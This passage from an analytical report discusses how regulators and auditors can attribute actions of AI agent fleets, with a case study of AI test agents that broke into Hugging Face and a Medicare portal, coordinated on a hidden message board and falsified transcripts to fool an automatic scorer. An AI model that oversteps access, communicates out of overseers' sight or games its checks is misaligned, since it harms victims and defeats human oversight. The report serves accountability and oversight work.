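Only the last of these would expose the five quotes, and then only if somebody compared the links. A customer who checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong. Arbel and colleagues leave it unclear how easily a customer could make the comparison. They want changes in an A-corp's ownership to go on a public record, but they also say the credential need not reveal the owner to a counterparty in ordinary dealings, just as a shop that accepts a credit card relies on the bank to know whose it is.

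The customer doesn't need the owner's name, because a registry could check the five credentials and report only whether any two have the same owner. That would protect honest operators' privacy and still expose the false competition, unless the owner had registered the agents through front men.

Knowing which models the instances ran on would not show which instances were in the same fleet. Five honest rivals might all use model A because it was the cheapest, and one dishonest firm could use five different models. Rivals that use the same model may still make the same mistakes, which is a separate problem.

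### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose the broker tells its customers that three agents review every invoice before it pays. Each reviewer misses 10 per cent of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1 per cent. If they make identical mistakes, the second and third reviewers add nothing and 10 per cent get through. Out of 10,000 false invoices, the broker would pay ten in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The customer has heard the same true statement in both.

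Real models fall somewhere between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from different companies, and each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the 400 pairs that all three judged. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always erred together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

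The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

By this measure, three judges supply about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

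The same correlation gives a rough idea of the broker's risk. If two reviewers each miss a share $p$ of false invoices and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.56\times 0.09 \approx 0.06.$$

So two reviewers would let through about 6 per cent, where independent ones would let through 1 per cent. If every pair among three reviewers had this correlation, the share missed by all three would be between about 2 and 6 per cent, at least twenty times the 0.1 per cent the customer might have assumed. Correlations between pairs don't determine the figure more exactly. The calculation assumes that models share errors about invoices as much as they share errors about the quality of answers, which the experiment did not test.

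Adding reviewers may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine somewhat older models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. "Wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of those answers may have been defensible. Still, item difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

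### Which facts would reveal the weakness?

Knowing whether the reviewers come from different suppliers is less useful to an auditor than it seems, because models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Sharing a maker was associated with only about 2 percentage points more agreement there, and about 7 on another leaderboard. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

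Mixing strong and weak models produced more independent errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A broker could therefore raise its reviewers' score on a measure of diversity while making their judgments less accurate.

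Tieman and Markou (2026) argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* for comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and the harness, rather than models alone. Their own experiment covered 38 models without any such additions. They used compression to measure how much two models' writing had in common. The most distinct fifth or so of pairs shared roughly half as much excess failure as the least distinct. This is encouraging, but it is unknown whether the result holds for complete agents.

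Connections between reviewers can also matter. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that, in software development, a second agent that reads the first one's code or reasoning may inherit its misunderstanding of the task. Keeping the agents apart should reduce this, but two copies of one model still share the same training, and the paper leaves open whether separation is enough. Using different coding agents doesn't guarantee independent failures either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that different agents had written for the same task. Of the 158 pairs for which a correlation between failures could be calculated, 87 failed in perfect agreement.

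The auditor would get the best evidence by giving the broker's three reviewers a few hundred invoices, some of them false, and recording which false ones each reviewer missed. The results could refer to reviewers 1, 2 and 3 without naming a model or showing an instruction, so the broker would reveal very little. The auditor would have to choose the invoices itself and make sure that the tested reviewers were the ones that did the daily work. It would also have to repeat the test, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes.

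A test of one fleet can't show how many other firms depend on the same model. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that groups of coding agents can approve the same security flaws repeatedly, and warns that an attacker could exploit those flaws across unrelated projects. If most freight brokers used the faulty version of model B, a regulator would want to know before the losses began. To find out, it would need to know how each broker's fleet is split by model and version, which the brokers could report in confidence.

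### What each task needs

| Task | Is the owner's identity enough? | Facts about the fleet that may also be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating a victim | Yes, if the owner is liable without fault and can pay | For negligence, the permissions, instructions and checks that applied to the instance that acted |
| Withdrawing a faulty version | No | The model and version that each instance actually ran, with proof that the list is complete |
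| Stopping a repeat offender | Yes, if the owner is the offender and has no front man | If the fault is in a configuration, which instances share it |
| Detecting false independence | Yes, if somebody can compare owners across fleets | A complete set of links between agents and owners, but no models or roles |
| Judging whether reviewers fail together | No | Their joint errors in a test, and whether they see each other's work |
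| Judging whether many firms would fail together | No | Each firm's split by model and version |

None of these tasks requires the broker to publish its list, and only withdrawing a faulty version may require somebody to check every instance in the fleet. The total number of instances is useful mainly for checking that this search was complete. If the broker reports 180 faulty instances and 820 sound ones, an auditor who knows independently that 1,003 were running can see that three are missing from the report.

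## What did investigators of the 2026 agent incidents need to know about the fleets?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents were probably its own. Five weeks later, outside investigators published an estimate of how many agents had taken part. Finding the owner and counting the agents required quite different records.

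### Whose agents were they?

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, called the break-in "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company did not yet know which language model the agents used, or even whether it was a hosted model or one that anyone could download.

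OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what followed. On 19 July a monitoring alert led its staff to agents misbehaving inside its own network, and at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar account, based on a talk by OpenAI at a security conference. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

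Investigators identified the owner from some credentials, a server name and an account name, none of which described the fleet's composition. This evidence became convincing when two companies compared what they had. A full list of OpenAI's agents would not have helped Hugging Face much at this stage, because Hugging Face had no way to match an intruder to an entry on it.

Hugging Face's records were detailed but showed little about the fleet. The company's later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions but attributes them to "an autonomous AI agent". OpenAI's records showed that hundreds of agents had been involved. Many had worked through the same outside computer, which may be why they looked like one intruder.

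Some of OpenAI's staff had known for weeks that the agents were communicating. On 27 June, responders to an earlier alert found agents in an ExploitGym run using an internal server as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. So information about the connections between the instances had not reached the people who needed it, though nobody was withholding it.

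### How investigators counted the participants

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

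OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. A list of the fleet drawn up on 7 July would have shown them as separate test-takers. By 11 July some were coordinating others, some were recruiting volunteers for risky experiments, and many had specialised in one part of the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator. OpenAI had assigned none of these roles, so the investigators had to infer them from what the agents did.

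The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues reduced these entries to more than 70,000 distinct messages and files.

The figure of about 1,200 agents evidently comes from a text search. OpenAI searched two models' ExploitGym transcripts for the name of the folder that held the message board. The name appeared in 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, for a total of 1,196.

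The figure of about 700 attackers involved more judgment, because it depends on what one regards as taking part in the attack. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. A court that considered only agents that had entered Hugging Face's systems would presumably arrive at a lower number.

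The agents' names were of limited use to the investigators. The agents chose these names on the board, and Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. The agents had this problem too. On 13 July, after one accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had published keys by the end of the day. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which run that was. To identify the run, the investigators had to find the transcript containing the action that wrote the message.

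### Was anybody missing from the count?

The investigators also used that method of tracing messages to check whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for each message's author in the transcripts. If they couldn't find an author, the transcripts were missing at least one agent.

| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts available | Result of the test |
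|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | No test yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, authors found for 3 |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Of 100 sampled messages on any subject, authors found for 99 |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they held only a minority of the relevant activity. After a more thorough search, OpenAI traced six of the 15 messages to their source, up from three. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only a quarter of them. Wijk and colleagues had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI at first preferred to proceed with the existing data because assembling more would take time. Without the test, Wijk and colleagues might have published an account based on less than a third of the incident.

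The last result is much better, though it doesn't quite prove that the list of participants was complete. Suppose that a share $q$ of all the messages came from agents outside the set. The chance that a random sample of 100 would include at most one of those messages is

$$(1-q)^{100} + 100\,q\,(1-q)^{99}.$$

For $q = 0.047$ this is about 5 per cent. The sample therefore supports the claim that the agents in the set wrote over 95 per cent of the messages. Wijk and colleagues claim slightly more than this, "well over 95%".

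But a sample of messages mainly detects agents that posted often. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If 50 agents had posted once each and were missing from the transcripts, the test would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of drawing any of their messages. The text search covered ExploitGym runs of two models, so it would have missed an agent that reached the board from another test. Wijk and colleagues accept that other models may account for a small part of the activity. A few agents that rarely posted hardly matter for understanding the attack, but they would matter to a regulator that wanted every participant shut down.

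### Could the investigators trust the records?

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made the record show a false result or a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. More skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to its servers. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

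Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had been reset. The investigators also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server that held an earlier message board. OpenAI told them that the change had erased the old messages, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Both statements could be true if the new server started empty and the old disks still exist, but the investigators had no messages from that period.

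Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), which was too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. Those agents made mistakes, and one mistake left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also ran on the same model as about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies from the agents but say they are not confident that they would have caught one. An auditor of a large fleet will probably have to use AI too, and it would be sensible to choose a model that isn't in the fleet.

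### Stopping the right agents

Hugging Face needed only the owner's name to know whom to deal with. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI needed to know which models were responsible and where else they were running. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI had to find every running copy of that model and its close relatives. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work involving this family of models had been shut down, but they had missed a little-used saved version of one of the models, which they shut down on 29 July. Nobody outside OpenAI could have compiled a list of the copies, and OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests according to the type of agent or task.

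Investigators needed to know about the agents' tasks and reasoning allowances as well as their models. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to join. The explanation was that very persistent agents had been given exercises they could not solve and a long time to work on them, and the split by model alone would have left out much of that.

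### What the public did not learn

The investigators saw far more than they could publish. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, but it could remove any non-public information from their report. Its removals included some figures for the size and budgets of the test runs, details of how it had trained and used the internal model, and parts of agents' names that revealed how much computing budget they had left. The private version of the report had more than a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. Neither OpenAI's own report nor the investigators' report gives the internal model's name.

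This selective disclosure worked fairly well. Readers learned roughly how many agents took part, the split between two models and how the agents worked together, without learning how to build the internal model. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. The missing budgets are probably the greatest loss. They make no difference to who was responsible for the attack, but another company checking whether its own tests were at risk would want to know how long an agent had to run before it went looking for the board.

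Readers have to trust the investigators on this, and the investigators depended on OpenAI. The company set the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and excluded the agents' later attack on its own systems and the quality of its response. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, the period given in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the credits. They admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

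In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash, if necessary by law. The criticism is fair on scope and editing but weaker on access to the transcripts, since OpenAI eventually supplied a nearly complete set for the period it had chosen.

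### When the evaluator keeps the records

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an easier task after 122 test runs in July 2026. It needed to know which model each run had used, and it already had the records of the runs. It could therefore attribute 17 unsanctioned actions to one model and two to another without waiting for a developer to identify its agents.

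Even so, the totals alone don't show that the first model was worse behaved. If each model had 61 runs, the first took unsanctioned actions more than eight times as often as the second. If the first had 110 runs and the second had 12, the rates were about the same. Anyone comparing the models also needs to know how the runs were divided between them. That is a fact about the fleet's composition, and a developer might regard it as harmless or might prefer to leave it out.

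The Institute's case and the Hugging Face break-in both happened during testing. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and harness made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how commercial fleets usually behave, though they are good evidence of what it takes to attribute an agent's actions.

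### When only the operator knows

In the third case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. Outsiders waited much longer to hear of this one. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. To know whom to hold responsible, the government only had to learn that the agent belonged to OpenAI.

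The twelve weeks combine two delays. For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so no disclosure rule could have made it report the incident, though better records of its own fleet might have helped it notice. Then, for between ten and forty days, depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI knew and the government did not. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking the facts, and how much of it the law allows is a separate question. The government could have shortened either delay by itself only if its own logs had shown whose agent it was.

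## How can an operator prove facts about a fleet without listing its members?

Most of what outsiders learned about OpenAI's agents in 2026 came from OpenAI or from investigators it had invited. Cryptography gives operators another way to support their claims. The freight broker could prove to a haulier that one agent is authorised to agree a price, or to a regulator that no payment agent runs a faulty version, and keep the rest of its list private. But these proofs are reliable only if the list is accurate, and some true answers reveal more than the haulier or regulator asked for.

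### A signed description with hidden fields

Agents that use Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, publish an "Agent Card" with their skills, addresses and login methods. Anybody who looks up the card sees all of it. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes SD-Card, a version whose holder can hide some of the fields. SD-Card uses SD-JWT, a format for signed records published as RFC 9901 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

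Suppose the broker's instance 412 runs on model A and may pay up to £5,000. The card works like this:

1. A registry that issues the cards draws a random number, the *salt*, for each field that the broker may want to hide. It bundles the salt with the field's name and value, for example (salt, "payment limit", £5,000).
2. The registry hashes each bundle with SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. It puts the hashes on the card where the fields would have been, adds the fields that everyone may see, and signs the card.
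3. When instance 412 deals with a haulier, it sends the signed card and only the bundles it wants to reveal, such as the payment limit. It also signs a short message with its own key, to show that it didn't copy the card from another agent.
4. The haulier checks both signatures, hashes the bundle it received and looks for the result on the card. If the hash is there, the registry vouched for that payment limit.

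The salts stop the haulier from guessing the fields it wasn't shown. Without them, it could identify the model in at most three tries. A payment limit would be little safer, since there are only 50,001 whole-pound limits up to £50,000 and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. A salt of 128 random bits multiplies the number of guesses by $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$.

Every field needs its own salt, because revealing a field also reveals its salt. The worked examples in the draft use the same salt for an agent's skills, its extra addresses and its protocol features, so anyone who saw one of these fields could start guessing the others. This is presumably a copying error, since the accompanying text calls for a random salt each time.

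Some fields are always visible, including the agent's name, purpose, software version, public key and permanent identifier. Nandakumar and Jennings want to prevent outsiders from linking an agent's dealings with different parties, but two hauliers who compared cards would see the same identifier and key. The design also treats an agent's skills as a single field, so an agent must show all of them or none. The broker would do better to give each permission a separate field. The number of hashes would then show how many fields the card hides, but Mih (2026), in *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules*, remedies this with decoy hashes that correspond to no field.

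RFC 9901 is a finished specification, but SD-Card is not. The version described here, an individual draft by Nandakumar and Jennings, was last revised on 2 March 2026 and has since expired. The IETF's record of 3 September lists a new draft, draft-nandakumar-agent-sd-card, as its replacement. Mih's draft covers records of what agents did. *Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) applies the idea to records of one agent handing its authority to another, so that a regulator, a counterparty and the public can each see a different part. These are also individual proposals, and any of them may change or lapse.

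### One line from a fixed list

A Merkle tree can show that an instance was on the broker's fleet list and that the broker fixed the list before a dispute began. A card shows only what a registry signed about one instance, so it can't establish either fact.

To build one, the broker hashes each entry $e_i$ with its own salt $s_i$ to get a leaf, $\ell_i = H(s_i \,\|\, e_i)$, where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. It then hashes these together in pairs until only the root $g$ remains. With four entries,

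$$g = H\big(H(\ell_1\|\ell_2)\,\|\,H(\ell_3\|\ell_4)\big).$$

The broker publishes only $g$. To prove later that entry 3 was on the list, it shows the customer the entry, its salt, $\ell_4$ and $H(\ell_1\|\ell_2)$. The customer calculates $\ell_3$, combines it with those two hashes and checks that the result is $g$. A false entry would fail this check because SHA-256 is collision-resistant.

For 1,000 instances, the broker adds 24 dummy entries to make 1,024, which is $2^{10}$. Each round of hashing halves the number of values, so there are ten rounds, and the customer needs one neighbouring hash (a *sibling*) for each. The ten 32-byte hashes take up 320 bytes, and the customer also needs the entry and its salt. The proof grows by only one hash each time the list doubles. *VERISBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) considers a tree of $2^{27}$ entries, about 134 million, and gives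 the proof as 26 hashes. By the paper's own definition it should be 27, which is only 864 bytes.

The salts prevent the siblings from revealing anything about other entries, but the customer still learns the entry's position and the approximate size of the list. If the broker lists its payment agents first, position 37 reveals the agent's role, so the broker should shuffle the list. Ten siblings also imply at most 1,024 entries. The broker could hide the size by building a tree with room for a million entries, which would add only ten hashes to each proof.

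The broker must also show everyone the same root. Otherwise it could keep one list for its customers and another for the regulator, and give valid proofs from both. A public log that allows additions but no deletions would prevent this if everyone checks the root there and the log accepts only one root from the broker for each moment.

### A statement about the whole list

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether every instance with payment rights runs an approved version. The broker could open the entries for sixty payment agents, but that would reveal them to the regulator and would not prove that there are no others. The broker needs a zero-knowledge proof that covers every entry.

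Cryptographers write such a statement as a relation between a public part, which the verifier sees, and a private part, the *witness*, which only the prover knows. Here the public part is the root $g$ and the set $V$ of approved versions. The private part is the list itself, with all its salts. Let $v_i$ be the version that entry $i$ runs, and let $p_i$ be 1 if it may make payments and 0 if not. Then the relation $R$ holds if

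$$\mathrm{Root}\big(H(s_1\|e_1),\dots,H(s_{1024}\|e_{1024})\big)=g$$

and, for every $i$ from 1 to 1,024,

$$p_i = 0 \quad\text{or}\quad v_i \in V.$$

The first condition forces the broker to use the whole list behind the published root, so it can't leave out any entries. To prove the second, the broker's software turns it into an equation. If $a_i$ is 1 for an approved version and 0 otherwise, the equation is $p_i(1-a_i)=0$, which fails only for an unapproved instance that can pay. Dummy entries have $p_i=0$, so they always pass. Adding the condition $\sum_i p_i = 60$ would also prove that there are 60 payment agents.

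The public part also needs a date and the fleet's name, or the broker could present last month's proof again. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) makes a similar point about proofs that an agent may perform a particular action. Its relation ties together the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy, and leaving any of these out lets someone reuse the proof where it doesn't belong. The paper's prototype does not yet include the circumstances.

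Even a perfect proof of this kind can reveal information useful to a thief. If the approved set contains only one version of model A, the proof shows that all the payment agents run on that version. The broker could commit to the approved set instead of publishing it, but then the regulator or an auditor would have to confirm that the hidden set was sensible.

### Tests on software inventories

No published system seems to make such proofs about an agent fleet. The closest tested systems hide a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), the inventory of components in a program. Suppliers dislike publishing these inventories for much the same reasons that the broker dislikes publishing its list, but buyers sometimes need an urgent answer. *ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital on the morning that news breaks of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common component.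 To decide whether to disconnect its clinical system, the hospital only needs to know whether the flaw affects that system.

The zkSBOM system proves that a component is or isn't on a committed list. It uses a *zero-knowledge set*, which hides even the length of the list. *TrustBOM* (Nguyen, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a buyer send a list of forbidden components and get back one proof that the software contains none of them. VeriSBOM, from Castiglione and colleagues, comes closest to the broker's statement because it proves that every component meets a policy.

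| System | What it proves | Cost | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSBOM | Every component comes from the official registry and meets a policy | About 13 KB per proof; time grows with the number of components | Not measured |
| zkSBOM | A given component is, or is not, on the list | 4–9 ms to make, under 0.5 ms to check, 1–3 KB | 17–120 further components if present, about one if absent |
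| TrustBOM | No item on the buyer's list is present | 2.4 s for 2 items and 178.9 s for 200; 0.28–21.4 MB | Not measured |

VeriSBOM uses two matching Merkle trees. The registry's tree has a leaf for every published package, and an auditor's tree has a 1 in the same position if the package meets the policy and a 0 if it doesn't. For each component, the supplier proves that it appears in the registry's tree and that its position in the auditor's tree holds a 1. A technique called *folding* merges each check into a running proof, so the final proof is no larger for 300 components than for three. If the auditor later changes a 1 to a 0, the root of its tree changes and old proofs stop working. This would be useful to a regulator that had just learned of a fault in model B.

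TrustBOM proves absence by giving every possible component a fixed position in a mostly empty tree with 256 levels. A 0 in a component's position means the component is absent from the inventory. The tree is large enough to prevent clashes. If the broker hashed the names of 1,000 instances to assign them to only 1,024 positions, about 360 would land on a position already taken. The time to make a proof depends on the number of forbidden items, not the length of the inventory, and is about 0.9 seconds per item on a rented graphics processor. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that ruling out all 6,125 vulnerable packages known for Maven, a system for distributing Java software, would take 92 minutes and cost $1.07.

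The leakage figures for zkSBOM are estimates from a model rather than results of an attack. Anyone can look up a public package's dependencies, so proving that the package is present also reveals them. Sorger and colleagues installed thousands of popular packages in each of four ecosystems and counted the other packages installed with each one. They estimate that proving one component's presence reveals an average of 17 others in npm (JavaScript) and 120 in Cargo (Rust). Proving a component's absence reveals the absence of 0.4 to 1.2 others on average. They regard these figures as upper bounds and stress that the leak comes from the answer itself, not the cryptography. An unproven "yes" would reveal just as much to anyone who believed it.

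Agent fleets may leak in the same way. If a popular harness always starts a planner, a searcher and a reviewer together, proof that a fleet has one of them reveals the other two. A buyer could also rebuild a TrustBOM inventory by asking about one component after another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests and watching for odd patterns. The broker could refuse questions that the other party has no reason to ask, but it would then be judging which questions about itself were legitimate.

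All three systems take the accuracy of the inventory largely on trust. Sorger and colleagues assume that suppliers write honest inventories, even though suppliers have reasons not to. Nguyen and colleagues rely on occasional audits of the software that builds the inventory, and concede that a supplier could commit to one program and run another. The proof software can also fail. A flaw in RISC Zero, which TrustBOM uses to make its proofs, once allowed a dishonest supplier to forge them.

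### Fleets that change by the minute

One commitment to a software release can serve for months because the release doesn't change, but the broker's list might be out of date within a minute. Updating the commitment is easy, because replacing one entry in a tree of 1,024 means recalculating one leaf and the ten values above it. Rebuilding the whole tree would also be quick, since zkSBOM took 0.27 seconds on a laptop to commit to 1,000 components from scratch.

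A new root every minute comes to 1,440 a day, or about 46 kilobytes. Publishing them could cost more than storing them. TrustBOM records its roots on the Ethereum blockchain at about three cents each, and at that price the broker's roots would cost $43 a day. The broker could instead combine each hour's sixty roots in a Merkle tree and record only the top value. This would cost 72 cents a day, but the latest roots would go unrecorded for up to an hour.

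Proofs about the whole list are much slower. Castiglione and colleagues report that a larger registry added about four seconds to the proof for a program with 300 components, an increase of less than 10 per cent, so the whole proof must have taken over 40 seconds on their laptop. Since the time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, a proof for 1,000 members might take more than two minutes, too long for the laptop to make one every minute. TrustBOM separates committing from proving, and the broker could do the same, committing every minute but making a proof only when someone asks for one.

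A list taken once a minute would still miss an instance that started and finished between two readings. The list should therefore cover every instance that ran during the period, with its start and finish times. The regulator could then ask about all the payment agents that ran on 9 July, including those that lasted twenty seconds.

Approving components is harder for a fleet of agents than for published software packages. Every copy of a published package is the same, so an auditor can approve it once. In a system like Claude Code, the model writes instructions for its subagents during the run, so nobody can approve them in advance. A proof could still cover each instance's model version, tools and permissions, but it would leave out the instructions, which may have caused the harm.

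One rule from VeriSBOM would be useful if it could be adapted. A component passes only if it meets the policy and so does everything it depends on:

$$C(p) = L(p)\prod_{d\in D(p)} C(d).$$

Here $L(p)$ is 1 if component $p$ itself meets the policy, and $D(p)$ is the set of components it depends on. $C(p)$ is 0 if $p$ or any component it depends on, directly or indirectly, fails the policy. For a fleet, $D(p)$ could be the instances that send messages to $p$. A payment agent would then fail if it took messages from an unapproved document reader, through which a thief might reach it. But agents often send messages to each other, which makes the rule circular because each agent's result depends on the other's. The auditor might have to treat such a group as one unit that passes or fails together.

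### A valid proof of a false record

In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) measured the speed and size of proofs that agents exchange while they work. In the paper's example, a trading agent has to show a risk agent that a client's order is within a $10 million limit. The order is for $7.35 million, but the risk agent learns only that it is within the limit. On one ordinary processor core, a proof about a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and its size was 608 bytes.

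Those figures are for proving that one hidden number lies in a fixed range. Gopalakrishna's limit check needs two such proofs, one for the order and one for the gap between the order and the limit, so the full check probably takes up to twice as long. That is still fast enough for most dealings between agents.

The broker could turn the method round to hide an instance's payment limit. A haulier who has quoted £1,200 has to know that instance 412 may agree to that price, but would bargain harder if it knew that the limit was £5,000. The broker signs a commitment to the limit $L$,

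$$C = LG + rH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and $r$ is a secret random number. Such commitments can be added and subtracted without opening them, so the haulier calculates

$$C - 1200\,G = (L-1200)\,G + rH,$$

which is a commitment to the difference between the limit and the price. Instance 412 then proves that this hidden number lies between 0 and $2^{32}-1$. It can't do so if the price is over its limit. But if the haulier may ask as often as it likes, it can halve the possible range with each question and find any whole-pound limit up to £50,000 in 16 questions.

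Gopalakrishna tried to cheat the system by altering proofs, reusing them for other orders and submitting a looser rule without the right signature. The system rejected every attempt. He also made 2,000 random forgery attempts, which all failed. He calls that a check on the code and bases his argument for security on the underlying mathematics.

A proof shows that a statement is true of the committed value, but not that this value matches the organisation's real records. Gopalakrishna calls this the *source-integrity gap* and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources needed to make proofs. If the broker's list has instance 412 running an approved version when it actually runs the faulty one, the broker can make a valid proof of a false claim. The broker may not be lying, since a tool that replaces a blocked model could have made the list wrong without anybody noticing.

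The simplest remedy is to make the proof where the data originates, so that the agent never handles the value, or to have that source sign the value. In a fleet, the supplier of model B might sign a record of which version answered each request. The broker could then not relabel the version without the supplier's help. The supplier would learn nothing new, because it already sees the requests.

Gopalakrishna's more ambitious remedy uses an *enclave*, a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement, or attestation, of which program it is running. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof incorporates a hash of the attestation, so nobody can pair either one with a substitute. He has built this but tested it only with a mock authority in place of real hardware, and he says the mock provides no security. Even real hardware would certify only the program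 that read the data. A broker that controlled the connection between the enclave and the records could still give that program the wrong list, so the enclave would need its own encrypted connection to the source.

The broker's payment system must also reject any request that lacks a proof. If it accepts some requests without one, an unapproved instance can make payments that way while every proof the broker publishes remains valid. Showing that the committed list contains the whole fleet requires separate evidence.

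### What totals give away

Even if an operator publishes only totals and opens no entries, a change in a total can reveal a single instance. Suppose the broker publishes its totals every ten minutes, and a haulier knows that instance 412 retired at 14:00 because it saw another agent take over 412's bookings. By comparing the totals from just before and just after 14:00, the haulier could work out how 412 had been counted.

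| | 13:55 | 14:05 |
|---|---|---|
| All instances | 1,000 | 999 |
| Can make payments | 60 | 59 |
| Run on model A | 700 | 699 |
| Run on model B | 250 | 250 |
| Run on model C | 50 | 50 |

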